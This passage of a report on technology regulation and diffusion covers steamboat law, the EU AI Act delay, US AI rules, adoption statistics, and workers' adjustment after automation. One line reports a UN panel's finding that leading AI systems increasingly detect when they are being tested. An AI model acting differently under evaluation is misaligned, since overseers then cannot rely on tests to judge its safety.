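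Steamboats fit the first half well. In 1824 Congress could have regulated a small industry but did not know why boilers exploded. Steamboats fit the second half less well, because by 1852 the industry had more than twenty times as many passenger miles, and Congress regulated it successfully. Drugs and cars were entrenched too. The owners' resistance made control harder, and the public bore most of the burden during the years of delay. Entrenchment seems to delay regulation more than it prevents it.

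In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) advised people to make decisions they could reverse, and to keep a technology flexible enough to change after they learned more. He did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma of control. This advice gets less attention than the dilemma itself. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with his work in depth.

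Lawyers describe a related difficulty, the pacing problem, which concerns speed rather than knowledge. The American law professor Gary Marchant defines it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as when "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (Marchant, 2011) argues that technology is accelerating while law is, if anything, slowing down, because legislatures are gridlocked, agencies rarely revise their rules and courts take years. This leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others under none. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) includes an example from privacy law, where regulators write rules for a technology that has changed by the time the rules apply.

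The dated cases support Marchant's claim that technology now spreads faster, but not that legislatures have slowed down, because legislatures were never quick. Parliament, for example, took 31 years after passing a factory act to establish factory inspectors.

The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they make major decisions, but may get it too late to act on it. The 40-member panel adds that methods for testing AI systems are underdeveloped and that leading systems increasingly detect when they are being tested. According to UN News (2026), the technology may already have moved on by the time the evidence arrives.

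With AI, a study can go out of date before lawmakers act on it, which is a new difficulty that Collingridge's dilemma does not include. Steamboat engines had reached their mature design by the end of the 1830s, so what the Franklin Institute learned in 1836 was still useful when Congress acted in 1852. If Congress took sixteen years to act on a study of AI systems, the systems studied would no longer be in use.

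### The case against early rules

Early rules can be wrong and hard to undo, which is a reason not to legislate before learning about a technology, even if evidence goes out of date. The House bill of 1824 proposed an inquiry into outlawing high-pressure boilers. Boats on the western rivers depended on them, and in the years before 1832 low-pressure boilers had injured more people. A ban would have crippled river transport with no clear gain in safety. Britain did pass a restrictive early rule. Its Locomotive Act of 1865 limited steam vehicles on roads to four miles an hour and required a person to walk ahead of them, and Parliament did not exempt light cars from such limits until 1896.

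A more recent example is the European Union's AI Act, which was due to impose its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The stated reasons were that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities meant to enforce the rules. The regulation also narrowed a definition that risked covering too many systems, and softened a duty on all companies to ensure that their staff understood AI.

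So some of the early rules were wrong, or at least premature, but they were not hard to undo. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, and EU governments gave final approval on 29 June 2026 (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Opinions differ on whether this counts as learning. The Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", while several groups on the right and in the centre thought the changes did not go far enough (Agence Europe). One drawback of Collingridge's advice is that an industry can more easily get a rule weakened if legislators can easily correct it.

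Lawmakers also used the same regulation to strengthen the Act, banning AI systems that make fake sexual images of real people without their consent, a practice that had spread since the original Act.

### The clock for AI law

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which is a convenient start date for measuring how long regulators took, though other dates are possible. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before most people had used a chatbot of this kind.

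| Date | Step | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US executive order on AI (revoked in January 2025) | 11 |
| June 2024 | EU adopts the AI Act | 18 |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | 37 |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | 46 |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect | 49 |
| December 2027 | EU high-risk rules begin to apply | 60 |
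| 2028 | Illinois requires annual outside audits | 61 or more |
| August 2028 | EU high-risk rules reach AI inside regulated products | 68 |

The EU's postponement did not affect other parts of the Act. The bans on certain practices and the duties on makers of general-purpose models already apply, and most transparency duties began in August 2026, as the law firm Steptoe (2026) points out.

American states have moved quickly too. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

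Federal policy has been less steady. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) came eleven months after ChatGPT and lasted less than fifteen months. In June 2026 President Trump signed a different order, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called an important step (Fortune, 2026). In September he signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord gives each company until 31 December 2026 to set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor, but there is no penalty for missing the date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor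 model safety'*). The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding (Open Magazine, 2026, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

The EU regulated AI quickly by historical standards. It adopted a general law within two years of ChatGPT's release and scheduled binding duties to take effect within about five. Of the cases in the table, only airlines were regulated faster. No single disaster forced the EU to act.

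AI regulation compares less well on enforcement, where most of the earlier delays occurred. If the AI Act took as long as steamboat law did to get from a first statute to working inspections, it would have them in 2038. The EU and Illinois have put their enforcement dates into law, which Parliament did not do in 1802, but the EU has already moved its dates once because it did not yet have enough inspectors or an agreed test, an old problem for regulators. Under the White House accord, as under the 1838 act, the companies pay the people who check them. The accord is weaker in that AI companies choose their own auditors, whereas federal judges appointed the steamboat inspectors. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors answer to professional regulators and can be sued, which is mostly not yet true of AI auditors.

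Laws and regulators move slowly compared with AI. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continues, task length will grow five- to sixteenfold during the EU's 16-month postponement. Steamboat traffic, by contrast, grew less than fourfold in the fourteen years between the weak act and the strong one, and the boilers hardly changed.

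The length of a delay in years also doesn't show how many people it affects. Cotton mills employed tens of thousands of apprentices when Parliament first acted. By July 2026 more than a billion people were using conversational AI every week, and no law yet required an outside audit of the companies that make it.

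## Statistics on how fast technologies spread and how long firms take to use them well

The histories of regulation relied on rough dates for when a technology became common. Economists can often be more precise, because governments and trade bodies have long counted telephone lines, tractors and kilowatt-hours. These statistics show how soon a technology reaches a country and how far it then spreads. A smaller group of studies finds that firms can take decades to use a technology well after they get it.

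### The S-shaped curve

The economist Zvi Griliches opened this field in 1957 with a study of hybrid corn seed in the American Midwest. He plotted the share of corn land that farmers planted with it, and the plots looked like a stretched letter S. A few farmers tried the seed, many more took it up within a few years, and the last ones followed slowly. The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic:

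Y(t) = c / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Y(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted by year t. The ceiling c is the share who will ever adopt, b is the speed of adoption, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. Adoption is fastest in year −a/b, when it reaches half the ceiling. It reaches 10 percent of the ceiling when a + bt = −ln 9 and 90 percent when a + bt = ln 9, so going from 10 to 90 percent takes 2 ln 9 / b, or about 4.4/b years. On such a curve, the two retraining paths in Levy Yeyati's model, which take 14.6 and 4.4 years, have speeds of 0.3 and 1.

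In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo sort economists' explanations of the S shape into two groups. The first group starts from differences between firms. Large firms with skilled staff gain from a machine early, while smaller firms wait until it suits them too. The second starts from contact between firms. People learn from those who already use the technology, much as an infection spreads, so adoption speeds up until few non-users are left.

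The formula's ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. The formula also counts each user only once, so a farmer who plants one field with the new seed counts the same as a farmer who plants every field with it.

### Arrival and intensity of use

A country can have a telephone exchange in its capital while most of its people cannot make a call. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, therefore estimated a technology's date of arrival separately from the amount of use. They inferred the date from the shape of the diffusion curve, so they did not need a record of the first telephone or tractor.

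Their reasoning is that a newly arrived technology grows fast, since each new way of using it adds a lot, and that growth slows as the additions matter less. Fink and colleagues write the simplified version as

log y = β₁ + β₂t + β₃ ln(t − τ − D),

where y is the output that a country gets from the technology, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The last bracket is therefore the number of years since the technology arrived. Suppose β₃ is 1 and there is no general trend. Use then grows at a yearly rate of one divided by the years since arrival. If somebody invented a machine in 1880 and its use in 1950 is growing by 10 percent a year in one country and 2 percent in another, it arrived ten years ago in the first and fifty in the second, which makes the lags sixty and twenty years. A country that uses twice as much of the machine in every year has a higher curve with the same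 shape, so its β₁ changes and its D does not. The full model also allows for income, because richer countries buy more of most things.

Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. This lag was shorter for newer technologies. In a 2008 draft, they reported that the lag shrank throughout both centuries, so the trend began long before computers. They also found that differences between technologies explained 54 percent of the variation in lags, while differences between countries explained only 18 percent.

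In 2026, Fink and colleagues at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and trademarks, extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries. They estimated that the average lag was 41 years and that use in developing economies was 53 percent of the level in advanced ones.

| Technology | Year of invention in the study | Average lag in years | Use in developing economies, as a share of the advanced level |
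|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 | 86% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 76% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

They summarise the trend as a fall from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 for those after 2000. The second figure is hard to reconcile with their own estimates, since the only technologies after 2000 are 3G and 4G, with lags of 7 and 2 years. Their method also makes these recent technologies look faster. They date solar power from a laboratory cell in 1954 but 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, which is the same problem with starting points that Ogburn had. Because the data end in 2023, a technology launched in 2009 cannot have a measured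 lag of more than 14 years. For mobile networks, they count everyone within reach of a signal, including people without a phone.

The method gave plausible and precise estimates for only 57 percent of country-technology pairs. Still, the speedup does not depend on mobile phones. Among technologies invented before 1990, the lag shrank by about 0.9 percent with each later year of invention, which would halve it roughly every 75 years.

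Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied 25 technologies and found that new technologies were reaching poor countries with less and less delay relative to rich ones, but that poor countries were falling further behind in how intensively they used them. In their model, these two trends together reproduce three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000.

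Generative AI has almost no adoption lag. According to WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days because people could reach it through their existing internet connections. By contrast, electric cars needed charging stations, and genetically modified crops take about 16.5 years to get from discovery to regulatory approval. So nearly all of the remaining delay for AI lies in how people and firms use it.

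### Motors, mills and the delay inside firms

The electric motor is the best-known example of a technology that firms were slow to use well. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand along the shafts, and the walls had to be strong enough to hold the shafts up. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many kept this layout and used each motor to turn a section of shaft for a group of machines, a system engineers called group drive. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, found that steam still supplied about 80 percent of the capacity for driving machinery around 1900. Electric motors supplied 78 percent by 1929, 45 years after their first use in a factory.

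The larger gain came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that this let owners put up light, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order materials moved through them, and rebuild one department without stopping the whole plant. In the three decades before the First World War ended, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

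Factory owners had a sound reason to delay electrifying. A firm with an old factory compares the cost of running it with the full cost of a new one, including the building. If goods cost $10 each to make in the old plant, and $7 each plus $4 for the building in the new one, the firm should keep the old plant until it wears out. David and Wright attribute much of the delay to this calculation. The comparison changed after 1914, when electricity became much cheaper, and again around 1920, when the end of mass immigration from Europe helped to push industrial wages 50 to 70 percent above their level of ten years earlier. Prices therefore explain part of the long delay. Electricity was also not the only cause of the gains of the 1920s, since assembly lines spread in the same years.

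Even firms with new buildings did not know how to lay them out. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) uses records of individual French cotton mills from 1806 and the 1840s. People spun at home before the spinning machines, so nobody had experience of running a spinning factory. The number of floors and the shape of the building varied almost at random in the early mills, and so did success. By 1840 designs had converged and productivity had risen by 82 percent, even though the mills in the 1806 records had already mechanised.

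Most of the worst cotton mills closed without ever improving, and better ones opened. Mills near a very productive mill did better than others in the early years, and later entrants outperformed older firms, which suggests that knowledge of how to organise a mill was spreading from place to place. The size of cotton's productivity gain is weaker evidence of this, because productivity in metalworking rose by 68 percent over the same period without any such reorganisation. Cotton's gains came from the disappearance of the least productive plants, whereas in metalworking and papermaking the whole range of plants improved.

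*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains why official statistics can make this delay look worse than it is. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year, and ten of them spend two years redesigning the firm's work around a new machine. The firm now makes 90 units a year with the same staff, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The ten workers are producing valuable new procedures and training, but statisticians do not count these as output. Afterwards all 100 workers return to production and make 120 units a year. Measured productivity rises by a third, which overstates the improvement because part of the gain is the return on two years of uncounted work. On a graph, the dip and later rise look like the letter J.

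However, the J-curve can be used to excuse too much. A firm that is investing in new procedures and a firm that has bought a useless machine both have low productivity at first, so poor early results are not evidence that good ones will follow. The J-curve is a convincing explanation only where there is evidence that firms redesigned their work, as there is for factories in the 1920s.

### How many people and firms use AI

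Trying AI is different from rebuilding work around it. Suppose an insurer takes ten days to settle a claim, and a clerk spends two hours of that time writing a report. Software that drafts the report in ten minutes saves the clerk nearly two hours, but the customer still waits almost ten days because the file sits in three people's queues. To gain much more, the insurer has to let the software settle simple claims immediately and send doubtful ones to one person. That requires new jobs, new rules about who may approve a payment and probably new computer systems.

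Most surveys measure whether people or firms have tried AI. *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (USAFacts, 2026) reports on a Census Bureau survey of households, and *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Jeffrey Allen, 2026) gives a figure for individuals who use generative AI at work. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) covers firms' spending, using data from the payments company Ramp, whose customers may not be typical. The Census Bureau also surveys firms every two weeks. The latest results appear in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) and, by size of firm, in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) examines depth of use, based on extra questions that the Bureau asked firms last winter.

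| What counts as use | Share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody in the household used AI in the past two months | 57% of US adults | June 2025 | USAFacts |
| A person uses generative AI for work | 41% | November 2025 | Jeffrey Allen |
| A firm paid for an AI product | More than 50% | September 2026 | FRED Blog |
| A firm with 250 or more staff used AI in the past two weeks | 40.7% | To October 2026 | Willison |
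| A firm of any size used AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% | To October 2026 | Kent Applied |
| A firm uses AI in four or more of its functions | About 8% | Winter 2025–26 | Bonney and colleagues |

The last figure combines two survey results: 18 percent of firms used AI, and 43 percent of those used it in more than three functions, such as marketing or IT. Of these measures, it comes closest to showing how many firms have redesigned their work around AI, though a firm can use AI in five departments without redesigning any of them. Two-thirds of the firms that used AI said it only helped staff with their tasks, and 2 percent had cut jobs because of it, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Only about one firm in ten answered the questions, so small differences between these figures mean little.

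Estimates of AI adoption depend on the survey's wording as much as its date. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". By that definition, the share rose from 4.6 percent in early 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group. The Bureau then asked about use in any business function, and the share was 17.3 percent. In October 2026 the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, so the next figures may not be comparable either. Estimates also depend on whether they measure the share of firms or of workers. A Federal Reserve note reported that about 18 percent of firms used AI at the end of 2025, but it also cited a survey in which 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, according to TechInformed.

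*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of the firms actively used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

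Firms have adopted AI about as fast as they planned. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent of American firms intended to use AI within six months, and the same share were using it by the end of June (Federal Reserve, 2026). In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20 and 23 percent of firms expected to be using it within six months, and the actual share by early October was slightly higher.

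A logistic curve through the Census figures for November 2025 and October 2026, with a ceiling of 100 percent, has a speed of about 0.5. On this curve, adoption would take roughly nine years to go from 10 to 90 percent, which is between Levy Yeyati's fast and slow paths, and half of all firms would be users around the end of 2028. But a curve with a ceiling of 50 percent fits the same two points, so we can't yet tell from these data which ceiling is right. With the lower ceiling, growth would already be at its fastest and would soon slow.

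### Will AI follow the old pattern?

The executives' answers and two centuries of precedent support those who expect AI to follow the old pattern, including Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the obstacles they have in mind, such as regulation, the cost of reorganising firms and opposition from workers.

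The other side argues that software agents (AI systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves) can do part of the reorganising. Whether they can depends on which causes of the old delays still apply.

Firms adopting AI mostly avoid the cost of replacing a serviceable plant, because they can rent AI by the month and use it in their existing buildings. Old computer systems are the closest equivalent to the factory shafts, since much of a bank's or hospital's work is arranged around them. AI agents should help here, because they can write the code that connects an old system to a new one, or operate the old system through the same screens a clerk uses.

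Finding the right layout is harder to speed up. A French mill owner discovered a bad design by building it. An insurer could have an AI agent run last year's claims through twenty different procedures in a week, but this works only where the records show which decisions turned out to be right. It would work well for claims and badly for choosing which products to develop. AI systems also keep improving, so a procedure designed around this year's system may be the wrong one next year. Cotton spinners had this problem to a much smaller degree.

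AI agents help least with settling who has authority. Someone has to decide who is responsible for a wrong payment, and managers, insurers, regulators and staff all have a say. Telephone companies had a related difficulty when they replaced operators with automatic exchanges, because so much else in the business depended on the operators.

Agents will therefore probably cut the delay from decades to years in work that is mostly software and easy to check, and by much less where a firm needs physical equipment or a responsible person's signature. Most of the survey evidence for slow change describes firms before they had capable agents, so it doesn't establish how quickly firms will change with them. The share of firms using AI in four or more functions should be a better measure of progress than the share using it at all. If the first share rises much faster over the next two years, agents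 are removing some of the delay.

New firms could also bring the change, as they did in cotton. An insurer that starts today can design its procedures around AI without having to replace old ones. If change came this way, the average established firm would show little gain until it began to lose customers.

These statistics measure use and don't show whether a society coped. The Census Bureau counts a firm as an AI user whether it retrained its whole staff or dismissed half of them. The French figures show an 82 percent rise in productivity, but not what happened to the spinners who had worked at home or the people in the mills that closed. In early evidence from the United States, Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more functions, and investing more in it, were more likely to report job cuts, while use by individual workers had no clear link with cuts. This is a correlation,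 and the job cuts are still rare.

When firms reorganise slowly, they can make many of their job cuts by not replacing workers who retire, but this could cover a much smaller share of the cuts if firms rebuilt their work around AI within five or ten years.

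## Labour-market studies of how long workers take to adjust

Company surveys show which firms have adopted a machine, but rarely what happened to the workers it replaced. To find out, economists use national figures on wages and output, which go back to the industrial revolution. They also use censuses, household surveys and payroll files, which start later but let them follow the same person for ten or twenty years.

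### Engels' pause

The economic historian Robert Allen (2005), in *Capital accumulation, technological change, and the distribution of income*, estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 37 percent between 1800 and 1840 and the rate of profit doubled, while real wages stagnated. In *Engels’ pause*, Allen (2009) named the period after Friedrich Engels, who had described it in *The Condition of the Working Class in England*. Allen thought the stagnation was part of how the economy grew. New machines increased the demand for capital, which raised profits and the owners' share of income, and the owners invested their profits in more mills and machines.

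Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees that output per worker grew faster than what a wage could buy, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true because, on Crafts's figures, wages roughly kept up with productivity when measured in the goods workers made but fell behind when measured in the goods they bought. Suppose a weaver's wage buys either 10 loaves of bread or 20 yards of the cloth he makes. Years later he makes 37 percent more cloth and his wage buys about 27 yards, so his employer keeps no larger a share than before. But cloth has become cheaper relative to bread, so his new wage still buys only 10 loaves.

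If Allen is right, stronger unions or earlier reforms could have won workers a larger share, but if Crafts is right, employers had less to give and cheaper food might have helped more. Parliament kept duties on imported grain until 1846, so on that reading the law still caused part of the delay. Either way, the delay lasted much of a working life, since a boy who entered a mill at fifteen in 1800 was fifty-five by 1840. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels Pause* (2019) draws a parallel with the United States, where typical wages had also stagnated for decades while profits soared.

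Averages cannot show whether any particular worker adjusted. If 100 weavers earn £10 a year and 100 factory hands earn £20, their average is £15. If a generation later 50 weavers have died and 50 young people have gone into factories instead, the average is £17.50, although no weaver's pay has risen. Researchers have to follow individuals to tell whether the average rose because workers' earnings recovered or because better-paid workers replaced them.

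### Telephone operators

In 1920, connecting telephone calls was one of the most common jobs for American women, and AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer. Over the next twenty years, AT&T put dial telephones and mechanical switches into more than half of the network. It usually converted smaller cities all at once, each on a partly arbitrary date. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, changed over in 1939.

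Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these dates as a natural experiment in about 2,850 cities, of which 261 changed over by 1940. Women are hard to trace through old censuses because most changed their names when they married, so the economists matched census records with family trees from a genealogy website. They then compared how operators and similar working women from the same neighbourhoods had fared ten years later, in cities that had changed over and cities that had not.

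Operators in the converted cities were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators a decade later, about a third below the rate elsewhere. Among these operators, women over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working, which accounts for more than half of the operators' jobs that their age group lost. The effect on employment was smaller and less certain among younger operators. Operators who kept working were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. A government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities found that 51 had work a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company. Many had spent time unemployed and earned less than before.

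The young women who came after them faced an immediate drop of 50 to 80 percent in a city's operator jobs. These jobs made up only about 2 percent of the group's employment at any one time, but turnover was so high that the loss may have closed off a first job for 10 to 15 percent of the largest cohorts. Even so, their employment rate did not fall. They became typists, secretaries and waitresses instead, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages had to drop much to make room for them. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for the women once they were available.

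The national figures show the same split by age. The number of operators in the telephone industry fell 16 percent, from 182,000 in 1930 to 153,000 in 1940. Over the same decade, the number who were young, white, American-born women fell by about 60 percent, while the number of all other operators rose by nearly half. Much of the industry adjusted by hiring fewer young women.

How easily the next generation found work also depended on local conditions. The loss of operators' jobs did more damage in manufacturing cities, which had less other work for young women, and in places where the Great Depression had cut demand. Because the census was taken only every ten years, the study cannot show whether the older operators recovered in the eleventh year or never did.

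### Routine jobs after 1985

Computers and industrial machinery spread through many occupations over decades, so they have no single changeover date. *Where Have the Routine Workers Gone* (Cortes, 2012) followed workers from 1976 to 2007 through a long-running American household survey. Cortes classed clerical, sales and production jobs as routine because machines could do many of their tasks. He classed service jobs as manual but not routine, and professional and managerial jobs as neither manual nor routine.

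In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) used the same data to follow people who held routine jobs in 1985. By 2007 their incomes had grown 16 percent less than those of comparable workers in other occupations, partly because of lower hourly pay and partly because they worked less. Pay in routine occupations had fallen by between 22 and 30 percent relative to other occupations since 1985. These workers would have avoided most of that fall if they could have left easily, but after 22 years they had borne about 70 percent of it. Lehr and Restrepo infer that only 2.7 percent of workers moved out of the disrupted jobs each year. At that rate, it would take about 26 years for half of them to leave.

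Cortes found one reason why people stayed in routine jobs. Compared with those who stayed, routine workers who moved into service jobs had wage growth about 14 percent lower over the first two years but 5 to 12 percent higher over ten years. A clerk who could not afford those first two years would sensibly have stayed and ended up worse off. Workers who moved into professional or managerial jobs gained over both periods, but they were mostly the ablest routine workers, while service jobs drew more of the least able. These gains therefore do not show what a typical stayer would have earned by leaving.

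After 1991, only about one routine worker in six left for another kind of job within two years. Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014), in *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, found that changes in young people's job moves mattered most in explaining the fall in routine employment.

### Imports from China as a stand-in for technology

Economists often study imports to learn what a technology might do. A cheaper shirt from abroad affects a worker who sews shirts in much the same way as a cheaper shirt from a machine, because in both cases the employer needs fewer people to sew. Lehr and Restrepo therefore use one model for both. Imports are also easier to measure. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its exports competed with the goods of some American towns much more than others.

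In an earlier review, *The China shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson reported that imports from China had challenged much of what economists believed about how labour markets adjust. Economists generally expected workers to move to other industries and regions, spreading the loss thinly, but the losses stayed in the places that had made the competing goods. The same economists' *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) found that import competition had stopped intensifying around 2010, but that exposed areas still had lower employment rates and incomes per head in 2019.

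Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, separated the recovery of an area from the recovery of its workers. They divided the country into commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, measured how much Chinese competition grew in each between 2000 and 2007, and followed jobs and people to 2019. Their results compare areas one standard deviation apart in exposure, roughly the gap between an average area and a clearly more exposed one.

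Areas exposed to import competition more than recovered the jobs they had lost. By 2019, employment outside manufacturing had grown by about 3.5 percentage points of the original working-age population, and total employment by 2 points, according to NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition*. But most of the new jobs did not go to the workers who had lost theirs. Many went to people who had been too young to work in 2000 or had come from abroad, and the jobs were often low-paid, in restaurants, shops, schools and clinics.

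The people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 did worse. Their employment rate fell by nearly 1 point in the first decade and took most of the second to catch up with that of manufacturing workers elsewhere. By then, the share still in local manufacturing was 1.2 points lower than among those workers, and the share in other local work was 2.5 points higher. Workers who had started in the top third of earners had almost recovered by 2019, after a bad decade. Those in the bottom and middle thirds were still less likely to reach a high-paid job, even some middle earners who never left manufacturing.

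These workers became 1.6 points less likely to take a job elsewhere, although standard accounts assume that people leave an area when its industry declines. As a result, an exposed area could have more jobs than before but a lower share of its adults in work. An official who looked only at the number of jobs in 2019 would have wrongly concluded that adjustment was over. Studies that Autor and colleagues cite found that import competition also increased crime, child poverty and deaths from risky behaviour.

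The comparison between import competition and technology fails in several ways. Imports often closed whole factories, whereas a firm that buys a machine usually stays open, may sell more because its costs are lower, and can move some of its staff to other work. Imports also affected fewer people. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that the jobs exposed to Chinese competition made up 1.6 percent of the American workforce, while the routine occupations in their study made up about 37 percent. The evidence on imports therefore shows how much harm a concentrated loss can do, but is little guide to how a country copes with a widespread one.

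The two shocks also differ in geography. Chinese competition hit factory towns, and a worker could in principle have moved to a city that made something else. AI affects office tasks in nearly every city at once, so moving would help less. However, many office workers have degrees, and it is less-educated workers who have usually stayed where they were after a local downturn.

### Why the young do much of the adjusting

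In each of these cases, existing workers moved slowly and newcomers adapted. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, explain this by skill specificity, which is how much the skills a new technology rewards differ from those used in the rest of the economy. They compared two American transitions, the spread of electricity and assembly lines in manufacturing after 1900 and the spread of computers and communications technology after 1980.

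The researchers gave each occupation an exposure score, which was high if many of its workers were in manufacturing (for the earlier period) or in industries that spent heavily on information technology (for the later one). They then tested whether exposed occupations grew faster than others, and for which age groups.

| | Manufacturing, 1900–1940 | Information technology, 1980–2019 |
|---|---|---|
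| When employment shifted | By 1920 | After 2000 |
| Relative wages in exposed work | Little change up to 1930 | Rose fast in the 1980s, then faded |
| Size of the shift over 40 years | About twice as large | About half as large |
| Response of under-30s compared with older workers | 21% larger | 124% larger |

The wage row shows a rise in the 1980s, about twenty years before employment rose, so employers wanted computer skills well before enough people had them. This helps rule out the simplest explanation for the slower change, that computers took longer to spread. If employers had wanted the skills only gradually, wages and employment would have risen together.

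To test whether skills were the obstacle, Adão and colleagues measured how far apart occupations are. They described each by its mix of manual, routine and cognitive tasks, and calculated the distance between two occupations as

D = Σ x · ln(x / x′),

where x is the weight of a task in the first occupation, x′ its weight in the second, and the sum runs over the three tasks. Suppose a farmhand's work is 60 percent manual, 30 percent routine and 10 percent cognitive, and a factory hand's is 50, 40 and 10. The distance is 0.02. If a programmer's is 10, 20 and 70, the distance from the farmhand is 1.00, roughly forty times greater. With the real data, the occupations that computers favoured were unusually far from the rest of the economy in 1980. The occupations that manufacturing favoured in 1900 were not.

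Their model turns this into a prediction about speed. In simplified form, how far a generation shifts towards the new kind of work is

shift = η · w + ψ · q.

Here w is the extra pay the new work offers today, and q is the extra pay a generation expects, when it starts work, to earn over its whole career. η measures how readily people move with the skills they already have, and ψ measures how strongly new entrants respond by learning different skills. η is low when skills are highly specific. If the premium is 10 percent and η is 3, relative employment in the new work immediately rises by 30 percent among workers of all ages. If η is zero, existing workers don't move.

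When η is zero, the shortage keeps the premium high, which draws young people into the new work. The economy then changes as they replace retiring workers. The model replaces one worker in 36 each year, so 24 percent of the workforce is new after ten years, 43 percent after twenty and 67 percent after forty. The shift can be faster than these figures suggest because the first entrants face the highest premium and choose the new work in large numbers.

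The economists set η to zero to match the computer transition and made it very large to match the manufacturing one, keeping the other values the same. People already working when the technology arrived could expect to miss about half of the adjustment in the computer case and almost none in the manufacturing case.

The explanation has gaps. The data cover only men, and because nobody recorded the tasks of each job in 1900, the economists assumed that occupations ranked much as they did in 1980. They also acknowledge that task distance may not account for all of the very large difference in η. Still, the main rival explanation, that moving was easier a century ago, looks weak, because many of the new factory workers had to leave the countryside for a city, with little insurance if the move went badly.

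### Evidence on AI from 2025 and 2026

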